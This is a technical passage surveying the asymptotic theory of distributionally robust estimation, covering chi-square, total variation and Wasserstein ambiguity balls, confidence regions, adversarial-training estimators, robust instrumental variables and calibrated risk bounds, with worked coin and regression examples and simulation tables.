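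Duchi and Namkoong find the same for linear regression with normal errors and squared loss. The gradient is $-\varepsilon x$ and the loss is $\varepsilon^2/2$, so the covariance of the two involves $\mathbb{E}\varepsilon^3$, which is zero. If the errors are skewed but independent of the covariates, only the intercept shifts, as with a fixed radius.

These results assume that the loss has positive variance at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. This fails for a fair coin, because heads and tails give the same loss at $\theta=1/2$. The penalty is proportional to $|\theta-\tfrac12|$, which has a corner at the target, so the estimate equals one half whenever $\hat p$ is within $\sqrt{2\beta}$ standard errors of it. At $2\beta=1$ this happens in about 68% of large samples. The uncorrected interval then covers the target 99.7% of the time, which is too cautious, whereas the same ball lowers coverage by 12 points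 for a biased coin.

Sticking can be an advantage, and it explains some of the best results for shrinking balls. Duchi and Namkoong construct a distribution on $-1$, 0 and 1 in which the middle value has probability $1/\sqrt n$ and the others are equally likely. They estimate the median, which is zero, using the loss $|\theta-x|-|x|$. The sample median lands on $-1$ or 1 in roughly a third of large samples, and its excess risk is then $1/\sqrt n$. The loss at $\theta=0$ is zero for every observation, so the penalty has a corner there that keeps the estimate at zero. With a radius of $3\log n/n$, they prove that the excess risk of the robust estimate is at most $45\log n/n$ with probability at least $1-4/n$. Because of the constant 45, this bound falls below $1/\sqrt n$ only when $n$ exceeds roughly 330,000.

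Duchi and Namkoong's simulations show a larger gain at ordinary sample sizes. They use 50 parameters and a loss that has no variance at its minimiser, and average over 1,200 replications. In one setting, the mean excess risk with 100 observations is 0.042 for ERM and 0.008 for the robust estimate. With 1,000 observations, it is 0.004 for ERM and zero, to within solver precision, for the robust estimate. The setup favours their method, as they say, and few real problems have a parameter at which every observation has the same loss.

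### Total variation

The critical radius of order $1/n$ depends on the smoothness of $f$ at 1. Blanchet and Shapiro show this with total variation, whose $f$ has a kink there. (Their $f$ lacks the factor one half.) Because the worst case moves probability $\delta$ from the smallest losses to the largest one,

$$R_n(\theta)=\delta\max_i\ell(\theta;X_i)+(1-\delta)\times\big(\text{mean of the largest }1-\delta\text{ share of the losses}\big).$$

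This exceeds the average loss by at most $\delta$ times the range of the losses. If the loss is bounded, the penalty is of order $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt\delta$, so $\gamma=1$. A radius of $\beta/n$ then adds a penalty of order $1/n$, which is too small to affect the limit, and the robust problem behaves like ERM. The penalty is of the same order as the sampling noise only when the radius is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

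The reason is that, for weights near 1, a smooth divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights, whereas total variation grows in proportion to the change. A tiny radius therefore allows comparatively large changes in the weights under a smooth divergence.

In the coin example, a total variation ball of radius $\delta$ contains the coins within $\delta$ of $\hat p$, so the robust estimate is $\hat p+\delta$. With 400 tosses and $\delta=0.5/n$, the estimate shifts by 0.00125, a sixteenth of a standard error. A chi-square ball with the same radius shifts it by a full standard error. Total variation needs a radius of $0.4/\sqrt n=0.02$ to produce that shift. The effect of a rate such as $1/n$ therefore depends on the divergence.

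### Balls large enough to contain the true distribution

Blanchet and Shapiro object to balls that contain $P_0$ with high probability, say 95%, because such balls usually lead to the dominant regime. How quickly this happens depends on how many features of $P_0$ are unknown.

If the data have $m$ categories and the ambiguity set is a chi-square ball, $2n$ times the divergence of $P_0$ from the sample is approximately chi-squared with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For the ball to contain $P_0$ with 95% probability, $2\beta$ must equal the 95% point of that distribution. For the coin, $2\beta$ is 3.84, and the coverage of the uncorrected interval is already down to 50%. With 10 categories, $2\beta$ is 16.9 and the shift can be as large as 4.1 standard errors. With 100 categories, $2\beta$ is 123 and the shift can be as large as 11.1 standard errors. For fixed $m$ the radius is still of order $1/n$,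 so the regime is formally the critical one, but the largest possible shift grows roughly like $\sqrt{m}$. If $P_0$ has a continuous density, no ball of finite radius contains it.

Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous distribution, but only if the radius shrinks slowly. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result that the transport cost between $P_0$ and the sample, with cost $\|x-x'\|^r$, is of order $n^{-r/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. The corresponding Wasserstein distance is of order $n^{-1/d}$, while the critical distance for smooth losses is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, these distances are about 0.4 and 0.01 with 10 dimensions and 10,000 observations, so a ball large enough to contain $P_0$ has about forty times the critical radius.

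A ball that contains $P_0$ protects against errors in the expectation of every possible loss, but estimating $d$ parameters requires protection in only $d$ directions. Blanchet and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, that with 95% probability the ball contains at least one distribution whose average-risk minimiser is $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. For chi-square this typically sets $2\beta$ to the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, however many values the data can take. The radius is then of order $1/n$ even for continuous data. The weaker requirement still leaves a shift, and for the coin the two requirements are the same.

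## What do confidence regions look like for Wasserstein balls?

The weaker requirement, that the ball contain at least one distribution whose average-risk minimiser is $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, leads directly to a confidence region. The region is the set of parameter values that each minimise the average loss under at least one distribution in the ball, and it contains $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ whenever the ball meets the requirement. In *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019) derive the size and shape of this set for Wasserstein balls, and the limit of the robust estimate.

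### The robust estimate as a shifted ERM estimate

Take the cost $\|x-x'\|_q^2$ and the budget $\delta_n=\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is a constant and not the dual variable of the same name. Suppose the worst case moves observation $X_i$ by a small step $\Delta_i$. The average loss then rises by about the average of $\nabla_x\ell(\theta;X_i)^\top\Delta_i$, where $\nabla_x$ is the gradient in the data. By Hölder's inequality and then Cauchy–Schwarz, this average is at most $\sqrt{\delta_n}\,S(\theta)$ in large samples, with

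$$S(\theta)=\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;X)\|_p^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The penalty is again proportional to the square root of the radius, so the critical radius is $\eta/n$. $S$ now measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the data.

Let $G\sim N(0,\Sigma)$ be the limit of $\sqrt n$ times the average loss gradient at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, with the sign reversed, and let $\Lambda_n$ be the set of compatible parameters. Theorem 1 of Blanchet and colleagues gives three limits that hold jointly:

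$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_{\text{erm}}-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to H^{-1}G,\qquad \sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to H^{-1}\big(G-\sqrt\eta\,\nabla S(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big),$$

$$\sqrt n\,(\Lambda_n-\theta_{\text{avg}})\to H^{-1}G+\Lambda_\eta,$$

where $\Lambda_\eta$ is a fixed convex set around the origin. The same random $G$ appears in all three, so it cancels when we subtract one limit from another. The robust estimate is therefore the ERM estimate plus a shift that is not random to leading order:

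$$\hat\theta_n\approx\hat\theta_{\text{erm}}-\sqrt{\eta/n}\;H^{-1}\nabla S(\theta_{\text{avg}}).$$

For a single mean estimated with squared loss, $S(\theta)$ is the root-mean-square distance between $X$ and $\theta$. It is smallest at the mean, so the shift is zero for every distribution, including the biased coin and the exponential, whose estimates shift under a chi-square ball. This assumes that observations may move anywhere on the line. In linear regression where only the covariates may move, at Euclidean cost, the gradient of $S$ at the true slopes is $\sigma\theta/\|\theta\|_2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The shift then pulls the slopes towards zero, though not always directly if the covariates are correlated.

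The theorem requires the loss to be convex in $\theta$ and twice continuously differentiable in both arguments, with a bounded second derivative in the data. A loss that grew like $x^4$ would fail, because moving a tiny share of probability very far would raise the expected loss without limit while staying inside the Wasserstein ball. The data need only a finite second moment, and the gradients need a finite variance. If several parameters tie for the lowest average risk, Blanchet and colleagues show that the robust estimate tends to favour those with small $S$, although sampling noise still affects which one it approaches. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) proves a similar central limit theorem with a shifted mean.

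### Which parameters are compatible with the ball

A parameter $\theta$ is compatible if we can move the data, within the Wasserstein ball, until the average loss gradient at $\theta$ is zero. For a mean, the smallest such move shifts every observation by $\theta-\bar X$, a squared Wasserstein distance of $(\theta-\bar X)^2$. The ball allows a squared distance of at most $\eta/n$, so the compatible set is $\bar X\pm\sqrt{\eta/n}$. Setting $\eta=3.84\,\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$ now the variance of $X$, gives the ordinary 95% interval, centred on the robust estimate.

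In general, write $D(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the loss gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_{\text{avg}};x)$ with respect to the data. At $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ the average gradient has size of order $1/\sqrt n$, and moving $X_i$ by $\Delta_i$ changes its contribution by about $D(X_i)\Delta_i$. By Lagrangian duality, the least cost of cancelling an average gradient $g/\sqrt n$ is approximately $\varphi^*(g)/n$, where

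$$\varphi^*(g)=\max_\xi\Big\{\xi^\top g-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\,\|D(X)^\top\xi\|_p^2\Big\}.$$

So $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is compatible when $\varphi^*(G)\le\eta$, and 95% coverage requires $\eta$ to be the 95% quantile of $\varphi^*(G)$. This quantile rarely has a closed form, but an analyst can simulate it:

1. Fit the parameter by ERM, and estimate $H$, $\Sigma$ and the expectation inside $\varphi^*$ from the sample.
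2. Draw many normal vectors with covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and compute $\varphi^*$ for each.
3. Take the 95th percentile as $\hat\eta$, and report the set of $\hat\theta_{\text{erm}}+u/\sqrt n$ with $\varphi^*(\hat Hu)\le\hat\eta$.

The norm in the cost determines the region's shape. Blanchet and colleagues draw the regions for a regression with two slopes, 100 observations and covariates with correlation 0.7. The region is a diamond for $p=1$, an ellipse for $p=2$ and a rectangle for $p=\infty$. The ordinary region from the central limit theorem is a different ellipse. With the cost $(x-x')^\top A(x-x')$, the analyst can choose the matrix $A$ so that the two ellipses coincide.

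The compatible region contains a robust estimate for every sample and every radius. For convex, nonnegative losses, Blanchet and colleagues prove that minimising over parameters and maximising over distributions can be done in either order without changing the value. The robust estimate then typically also minimises the average loss under the worst-case distribution in the ball. In some samples, no robust estimate minimises the average loss under any distribution in the ball, but one does for some distribution in any larger ball, however small the increase. The region's formal definition includes these limiting cases.

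### A regression simulation

Blanchet and colleagues simulated regressions with two slopes, error variance 1 and 100 observations, using the Euclidean cost. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of six designs. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each region contained the true slopes and the percentage in which the ordinary region contained the robust estimate.

| True slopes | Correlation of covariates | Wasserstein region contains true slopes | Ordinary region contains true slopes | Ordinary region contains robust estimate | Limiting length of shift |
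|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 99.4% | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 97.1% | 2.0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.95 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 94.6% | 95.4% | 93.7% | 5.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 100% | 1.7 |
| (1, 0) | −0.95 | 95.3% | 94.9% | 91.2% | 5.2 |

Both regions have close to 95% coverage in every design. The 75.8% is the share of datasets in which the robust estimate fell inside the ordinary region around the ERM estimate. In the same design, that region contained the true slopes 94.4% of the time.

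The last column follows from the shift formula and gives the length of the shift in units where the ordinary region has radius 2.45. Since the shift is not random in the limit, the probability that the ordinary region contains the robust estimate converges to one if this length is below 2.45 and to zero if it is above. Blanchet and colleagues note that the probability converges to zero for the third design. By the same calculation, it also converges to zero for the two designs with slopes (1, 0) and correlated covariates, although it was still above 90% at 100 observations.

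At this sample size, the third design is far from its asymptotic limit. The formula predicts a shift of 3.9 in a slope vector of length 0.71. The estimate cannot shift that far because the penalty shrinks it no further than zero, and in most of these datasets the robust estimate is exactly zero. The ordinary region contains zero in about 73% of samples, close to the simulated 75.8%.

Regions with equal coverage can differ in size. In the limit for the third design, the Wasserstein region is 3.6 times as long as the ordinary region in the direction that the data determine poorly, and 19% narrower in the other direction. Its area is almost three times as large, and the extra length keeps the robust estimate inside the region.

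### Subtracting the shift

An analyst who has only the robust fit can still recover a centred estimate. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning*, estimate the shift at the robust estimate and subtract it:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}}=\hat\theta_n+\sqrt{\eta/n}\;\hat H^{-1}\nabla\hat S(\hat\theta_n).$$

For linear regression, the correction is $\sqrt{\eta/n}\,\sigma$ times the inverse second-moment matrix of the covariates times $\hat\theta_n/\|\hat\theta_n\|_2$. Xie and Huo derive similar formulas for logistic and Poisson regression and prove that the adjusted estimate has the same normal limit as ERM.

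The experiments use two independent standard normal covariates, sample sizes from 500 to 2,000, and values of $\sqrt\eta$ from 1.5 to 3. At every sample size and radius, the adjusted estimate had a lower mean squared error than the robust one in both linear and logistic regression. In some logistic datasets, however, the adjustment increased the error. The evidence is thin, with only five datasets per sample size and no comparison with ERM.

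The choice of radii also favours the adjustment. In the linear design, the errors have standard deviation 0.1 and the slope vector has length 1. Under the limit theory, the robust estimate's mean squared error is $(2+\eta)/2$ times that of the adjusted one, or 2.1 times at $\sqrt\eta=1.5$ and 5.5 times at $\sqrt\eta=3$. But $\sqrt\eta\approx0.24$ is enough for the compatible region to have 95% coverage, and at that radius the shift adds only 3% to the mean squared error.

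### Observations that cannot move freely

Many variables have natural limits, such as proportions between 0 and 1, and an analyst may want the ball to include only distributions within them. Blanchet and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't change the limit of the compatible region if the true distribution puts no probability on the boundary of the permitted set. The coin doesn't meet this condition because all its probability is on the boundary. The table shows the region under three restrictions, for 80 heads in 400 tosses and $\eta=3.84\times0.16$.

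| Permitted values | Compatible region | Coverage when $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | 0.161 to 0.239 | 95% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.182 to 0.235 | 77% |
| Only 0 or 1 | 0.198 to 0.202 | 5% |

In the second row, tails can only move up and heads can only move down, so the same budget moves the mean less. In the third row, an outcome can only change by a full unit, so the region's width is of order $1/n$ and its coverage tends to zero. The analyst should therefore check how much of the data lies at the limits of its allowed range before using an $\eta$ calibrated for unrestricted data.

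For the robust estimate, Blanchet and colleagues show that the limit still holds under linear inequality constraints, but the conditions are stricter. The permitted set must be bounded, the constraints must be linearly independent, and the data must have a density. The worst case then pushes only a share of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the observations to the boundary, too few to change the limit. An equality constraint, such as two measurements that must always agree, applies to every observation and so changes the shift. For a loss linear in the data and quadratic in the parameter, the penalty under Euclidean cost is then the length of the projection of $\theta$ onto the directions in which the data may move, instead of the length of $\theta$.

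### Norms with corners and adversarial training

Theorem 1 excludes $q=1$ and $q=\infty$ because $S$ may have a corner at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ in those cases. For $q=\infty$, the regression penalty contains $\|\theta\|_1$, the sum of the absolute slopes, which has a corner wherever a slope is zero.

The same norm appears in adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst small perturbation of each observation. Here every observation has its own limit, whereas the Wasserstein ball so far limits only the average squared movement. The resulting problem equals DRO with a type-$\infty$ Wasserstein ball. In a second paper, Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, study generalised linear models in which each covariate may move by up to $\delta_n$. To first order the perturbation adds the penalty

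$$\delta_n\,\|\theta\|_1\;\mathbb{E}\,|\ell'|,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the linear prediction $x^\top\theta$. Because $\delta_n$ is a distance and not a squared distance, its critical size is $\eta/\sqrt n$.

At that size, the limit resembles that of the lasso, which has the same kind of penalty. Suppose the covariates are independent standard normal variables, the errors are normal and $\eta=1$. The estimate of each nonzero slope shifts towards zero by 0.80 standard errors, so an uncorrected 95% interval covers the true slope about 87% of the time. When the true slope is zero, the estimate is exactly zero with probability 0.57 in the limit, and the interval covers zero 99% of the time. For norms with $q$ strictly between 1 and $\infty$, Xie and Huo find a shifted normal limit with no probability at zero.

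With seven true zeros, as in one of Xie and Huo's designs, the estimate sets all seven slopes to zero in only about 2% of large samples, even though it sets each one to zero with probability 0.57. They therefore propose an adaptive version. It first fits ERM, then allows covariate $j$ to move by up to $\delta_n/|\hat\theta_{\text{erm},j}|$, so covariates with small estimated slopes may move further. If $\delta_n$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ but slower than $1/n$, this version identifies exactly which slopes are nonzero with probability tending to 1. The shift also disappears, and the nonzero slopes have the same limiting distribution as if the analyst had known which slopes to include.

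This result holds for fixed slopes. If a slope shrinks as the sample grows, staying three standard errors from zero, the adaptive method still sets its estimate to zero with probability tending to 1, and a zero-width interval at zero would miss the true slope. The same problem arose for the coin near the corner of its robust target.

The table gives the estimation errors (the length of $\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{avg}}$) that Xie and Huo report for ten covariates.

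| Perturbation limit | Linear, $n=100$ | Linear, $n=1{,}000$ | Logistic, $n=1{,}000$ | Logistic, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.567 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| $n^{-1}$ | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.316 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.014 |

Xie and Huo conclude that $n^{-1/2}$ generally performs best among the non-adaptive limits. This holds for large samples in logistic regression, where only two small slopes are nonzero and shrinkage helps, but in linear regression $n^{-1}$ was better at every sample size they tried. Each model's errors come from the first $n$ observations of one simulated dataset, so small differences may be noise.

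### Balls of fixed radius

When the radius stays fixed, the Wasserstein problem also has a dual form that is an ordinary average, minimised over $\theta$ and a single extra scalar:

$$R(\theta;P)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_P\sup_{x'}\big[\ell(\theta;x')-\lambda\,c(X,x')\big]\Big\}.$$

Where the inner maximiser is unique and varies smoothly, the argument for f-divergences should carry over, with $d+1$ parameters in place of $d+2$. Regression through the origin with one covariate is simple enough to check directly. If only the covariate may move, and the slope is positive and not too close to zero, the robust estimate is

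$$\hat\theta_{\text{erm}}-\frac{\sqrt\delta\;\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{v(v-\delta)}},$$

where $v$ is the average of $X^2$, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual and $\delta<v$. This is a smooth function of sample averages, so the delta method gives a normal limit. For a true slope of 1, standard normal covariate and errors, and $\delta=0.04$, the robust target is 0.796 and the limiting variance is 1.11, compared with 1 for ERM.

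Recent theorems for more general problems with fixed perturbations or fixed regularisation concern other quantities. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) fix the adversary's budget in classification and prove central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk over all classifiers. One theorem is centred at the expected value of the empirical risk, so it does not account for that risk's bias. The other is centred at the population risk, but only after smoothing. They also prove that the robust classifiers converge, but do not give a limit distribution for their error.

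Entropy regularisation can also make the limit regular. It adds a penalty to the transport problem that spreads out the movement of probability, and the Sinkhorn algorithm solves the penalised problem quickly. *Partial identification with entropy regularized optimal transport* (2026) estimates a bound on a quantity that the data cannot determine exactly. With the regularisation held fixed, it proves that the estimator has a root-n normal limit with a variance that can be estimated from the data, provided the number of Sinkhorn iterations grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size.

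*Forward Tangent-Centered Sinkhorn DRO* (2026) covers data in a fixed number of categories. Entropy alone would move the centre of the ball towards the uniform distribution, so the method corrects the cost to keep the centre at the reference distribution. The corrected cost is approximately quadratic near the centre, which implies a radius of order $1/n$, as with chi-square. The method sets the radius using an estimate of the cost's Hessian. None of these three papers derives a limit distribution for a parameter fitted with a fixed-radius ball.

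### Instrumental variables

A fixed Wasserstein ball leaves the target unchanged in one regression problem. Suppose we want the causal effect $\theta_0$ of years of schooling on wages. Least squares is biased because ability, which we can't observe, affects both. Two-stage least squares instead uses an instrument, a variable such as living near a college that affects schooling but has no other connection with wages. It predicts schooling from the instrument and then regresses wages on the prediction.

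Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, first replace both the outcome and the covariates by their predictions from the instruments, then apply DRO with a Wasserstein ball of squared radius $\rho$ around the predicted data. With $\gamma$ for the coefficients that link instruments to covariates and $\Sigma_Z$ for the second-moment matrix of the instruments, the estimate converges to the minimiser of

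$$\sqrt{(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\gamma^\top\Sigma_Z\gamma\,(\theta-\theta_0)}+\sqrt{\rho\,(1+\|\theta\|^2)}.$$

The first term is zero at $\theta_0$, because the instruments do not predict the error there, and increases linearly in every direction away from it, with slope at least the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $\gamma^\top\Sigma_Z\gamma$. The slope of the second term is always below $\sqrt\rho$, so if $\rho$ is no larger than that eigenvalue, the penalty can't move the minimum, and the estimator is consistent for $\theta_0$ at a fixed radius. The eigenvalue measures the strength of the instruments and can be estimated. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Qu and Kwon's one-dimensional example, the eigenvalue is 1, and the minimum stays at $\theta_0=1$ for every $\rho$ up to 2.

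The usual confidence interval can be invalid even when the estimator is consistent. Qu and Kwon show that with one instrument and one covariate, the estimator has the same normal limiting distribution as two-stage least squares. With more instruments than covariates, the limit generally differs. For one covariate and two instruments with $\theta_0>0$, their theorem gives a limit equal to a normal variable minus a positive multiple of the absolute value of an independent normal variable. When $\theta_0=1$, the eigenvalue is 1 and $\rho=0.5$, the estimate is too low by 0.46 standard errors on average, and the usual 95% interval covers $\theta_0$ about 91% of the time.

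Qu and Kwon are mainly concerned that the instruments may be invalid, for example because they affect the outcome directly. They ran simulations with 2,000 observations, 500 repetitions and a true effect of 1. With valid instruments, two-stage least squares and the robust estimator both had a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.21 for least squares. When the instruments had a direct effect of 0.4 and a coefficient of 0.4 on the hidden confounder, the error was 0.25 for two-stage least squares and 0.07 for the robust estimator. When both values were 0.8, the errors were 0.82 and 0.14. All the invalid designs have positive direct effects and positive or no confounding of the instrument, which push the two-stage estimate above the true effect, while the robust estimator's penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. With a negative direct effect, the two biases could add up instead of cancelling.

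## Can the robust risk itself serve as a confidence bound?

A robust fit returns a parameter estimate and the minimum worst-case risk on the sample. Analysts often care more about the risk value because it looks like an upper bound on future losses. At a fixed radius, this value only estimates the population worst-case risk and is too low about half the time. With a radius of order $1/n$, it can be a calibrated upper bound on the average risk.

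### The worst-case risk at a fixed radius

By the earlier limit theorem, with $H$ the dual integrand and $v^*$ the optimal $(\theta,\lambda,\eta)$,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R(\hat\theta_n;\hat P_n)-R(\theta^*;P_0)\big)\;\to\;N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}H(v^*;X)\big).$$

Blanchet and Shapiro state the ERM version of this limit for a compact parameter set and a loss that is Lipschitz in the parameter, with a Lipschitz constant that has a finite second moment. The dual problem satisfies the same conditions when $\lambda$ is bounded away from zero and $H$ has enough finite moments.

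For the coin with $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, $H$ equals 0.23 on heads and 0.0925 on tails. Its mean is the worst-case risk, 0.12, and its standard deviation is $0.1375\times0.4=0.055$. The delta method gives the same standard deviation, because the worst-case risk is $q_+(1-q_+)/2$ and its slope in $p$ is $0.1\times1.375=0.1375$.

The standard error is therefore the standard deviation of the fitted $H(\hat v_n;X_i)$ divided by $\sqrt n$, and computing it doesn't require inverting a Hessian. The weighted losses $L_i\ell_i$ have the same mean, 0.12, but their standard deviation is also 0.12, so using them instead would more than double the standard error.

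With 80 heads in 400 tosses, the 95% interval for the worst-case risk is 0.115 to 0.125, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.1245. The upper bound also holds for the worst-case risk of the fitted prediction, which exceeds the minimum only by order $1/n$, so it bounds the expected loss under any coin in the ball around the true one. The point estimate of 0.12 has no such guarantee and, like the in-sample loss of ERM, is slightly too low on average, here by about 0.0004, or 0.15 standard errors.

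Near the corner at $p_0\approx0.276$, an interval for the risk also has poor coverage, but the misses hardly matter. At $p=0.27$ and 400 tosses, the interval contains the worst-case risk in only about 60% of samples. In nearly all the misses, the estimate is exactly 0.125, while the true value is 0.12497.

The fixed-radius robust risk is a safe but loose upper bound on the average risk. It exceeds the optimal average risk of 0.08 with probability tending to 1, and the gap does not vanish as the sample size grows.

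### A calibrated interval for the average risk

Duchi and colleagues shrink the ball at rate $1/n$ and choose its size so that the bound is calibrated. They construct an interval for the optimal average risk $r_0=\min_\theta\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\ell(\theta;X)$. For every distribution $Q$ in the ball around the sample, they take the lowest average loss that any parameter attains under $Q$. The interval runs from the smallest of these values, $l_n$, to the largest, $u_n$. If the loss is convex, $u_n$ equals the optimal value of the robust problem, which the solver already reports.

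The method generalises empirical likelihood, which Art Owen developed for means. Owen's version uses the likelihood ratio to measure how far a reweighting is from the sample, which corresponds to $f(t)=-2\log t+2t-2$. Duchi and colleagues allow any $f$ that is smooth near 1, and any target that varies smoothly with the distribution.

Calibration follows from the earlier expansion at radius $\beta/n$, which has a mirror image for the lowest expected loss. With $f''(1)=1$, the two extremes are

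$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;X_i)\;\pm\;\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n}}\;\operatorname{sd}\big(\ell(\theta;X)\big),$$

up to an error smaller than $1/\sqrt n$, uniformly in $\theta$. Now minimise over $\theta$. If $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the only minimiser of the average risk, a small perturbation of the risk changes its minimum, to first order, by the perturbation's value at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. So $l_n$ and $u_n$ equal the expression above at $\theta=\theta_{\text{avg}}$. Since $r_0$ is the expected loss at that point, the interval contains $r_0$ when the sample average there is within $\sqrt{2\beta}$ standard errors of its expectation. By the central limit theorem,

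$$\Pr(l_n\le r_0\le u_n)\;\to\;\Pr\big(|Z|\le\sqrt{2\beta}\big)=\Pr\big(\chi^2_1\le2\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is standard normal and $\chi^2_1$ is its square. For 95% coverage, set $2\beta=1.96^2=3.84$. The analyst never estimates the variance of the loss, because the size of the ball's effect already depends on it.

For an upper bound alone, $2\beta=1.645^2=2.71$ is enough. In the coin example with 80 heads in 400 tosses, this gives an upper bound of 0.0893 on the optimal average risk, whose true value is 0.08. The two-sided setting gives a ball of coins whose heads probabilities run from 0.161 to 0.239. The lowest risk under heads probability $q$ is $q(1-q)/2$, so the interval is 0.0675 to 0.0910. The normal approximation, the ERM risk plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.0682 to 0.0918.

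Computing $l_n$ is generally not a convex problem, so Duchi and colleagues replace $l_n$ with a one-step version, which fixes $\theta$ at the ERM estimate and finds the lowest reweighted loss there. This version has the same limiting coverage and gives 0.0682 for the coin.

### Which radius the software expects

Duchi and colleagues scale $f$ so that $f''(1)=2$, which gives $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ for chi-square. They write the radius as $\rho/n$, so their $\rho$ equals $2\beta$, and they prescribe $\rho=3.84$. With $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, the matching radius is $1.92/n$. Combining this half-scaled $f$ with a radius of $3.84/n$ makes the interval $\sqrt2$ times too wide, with limiting coverage of 99.4%.

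The mistake is easy to make, because the paper's simulation section gives $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$ alongside $\rho=3.84$. The simulated coverage settles near 95%, so the computations evidently used the other scaling. The version Duchi and colleagues published in 2021 also gives the constant $1+2k(k-1)\rho/n$ in its threshold formula for Cressie–Read balls, but their scaling requires $1+k(k-1)\rho/(2n)$, the constant in the preprint. For chi-square, the published constant doubles the margin.

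### Why one degree of freedom is enough

The quantile has one degree of freedom because the target is a single number, no matter how many parameters the model has or how many values the data can take. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) follows the common practice of covering the whole distribution, which takes $m-1$ degrees of freedom for $m$ categories. With 100 categories, this puts the risk bound about 11 standard errors above the sample average instead of 2.

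The interval is wider still if the radius comes from a bound that holds at every sample size. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives a commonly used bound, in which the probability that the KL divergence of the sample from the true distribution exceeds $r$ is at most $(n+1)^Ke^{-nr}$ for $K$ categories. For 400 tosses of a coin, 95% coverage then requires $r\approx0.037$, against 0.0048 from the chi-square limit, which makes the interval for $p$ about 2.8 times as wide. The same paper notes that a smaller ball can guarantee the bound on the risk even when it has zero probability of containing the true distribution, as happens with continuous data.

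Bounding several risks at once takes more degrees of freedom. For two fixed decisions whose losses are not perfectly correlated, a joint 95% confidence region for the average risks uses the chi-square quantile with two degrees of freedom, 5.99. *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (2025) extends this construction to vectors that are sums of means from several samples. Its confidence region is the set of values that distributions in the ambiguity set can attain.

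### Simulated coverage

Duchi and colleagues compare the one-step robust interval with the normal interval on three problems, using a chi-square ball and a nominal level of 95%. The portfolio problem has 20 assets with normal returns. The newsvendor problem sets stock levels for 20 items. The third problem estimates average value at risk for a mixture of seven distributions, either normal or with tails that fall like $t^{-3}$ or $t^{-5}$. Each cell of the table gives the percent coverage of the robust interval, then of the normal interval.

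| Problem | $n=20$ | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 75 / 89 | 91 / 94 | 95 / 95 | 96 / 96 | – |
| Newsvendor | 30 / 91 | 78 / 86 | 93 / 94 | 95 / 95 | – |
| Average value at risk, normal | 92 / 95 | 94 / 94 | 95 / 95 | 94 / 94 | – |
| Average value at risk, tail $t^{-3}$ | 29 / 100 | 46 / 100 | 53 / 98 | 67 / 95 | 94 / 94 |
| Average value at risk, tail $t^{-5}$ | 35 / 100 | 56 / 100 | 59 / 97 | 69 / 96 | 95 / 95 |

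The exact limit is thus a poor approximation in small samples, and with heavy tails even 10,000 observations can be too few. Duchi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to optimism that remains in the robust estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because the normal interval is centred on the ERM risk, which is also optimistic.

The normal interval's advantage comes from its width. For a chi-square ball, by Cauchy–Schwarz, the highest reweighted loss at the ERM estimate is at most the upper end of the normal interval, and minimising over $\theta$ can only lower it. The one-step lower end is never below the normal one, so the robust interval lies inside the normal interval in every sample. In the published version, Duchi and colleagues describe their interval as typically tighter and acknowledge that this reduces coverage in small samples.

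Reweighting also can't produce a loss that the sample lacks. Suppose a decision has a loss of 1 with probability 0.02 and no loss otherwise. About 13% of samples of size 100 contain no loss. In those samples the upper bound on the risk is zero, and the normal interval fails too.

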